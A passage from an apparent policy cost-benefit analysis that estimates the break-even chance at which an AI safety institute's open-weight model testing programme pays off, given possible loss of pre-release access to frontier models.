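so the programme pays if the chance of such a cut-off within three years is above about 34%. The answer depends heavily on how long the cut-off lasts.

| Access lost over three years | Share of work lost (L) | Break-even chance (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days in each year | 0.03 | Does not pay even if certain |
| One full year | 0.22 | 34% |
| All three years | 0.67 | 11% |

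Counting the days without access probably understates the harm of short cut-offs. On 22 September, while AISI's access was in doubt, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An institute that gets a model only after its release can still study it, but too late for the company to fix what the institute finds before the public can use the model.

The programme may also take less extra capacity than assumed. Open-weight models deserve testing anyway, because criminals can download them too. If the institute would have done half of this work without any threat to its access, the programme takes only an extra 1.5% of capacity, and the break-even chance of a one-year cut-off falls to about 17%. The two cut-offs of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of how likely a one-year cut-off is. But on these assumptions, the programme is worth starting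 now for anyone who puts that chance at 20%.
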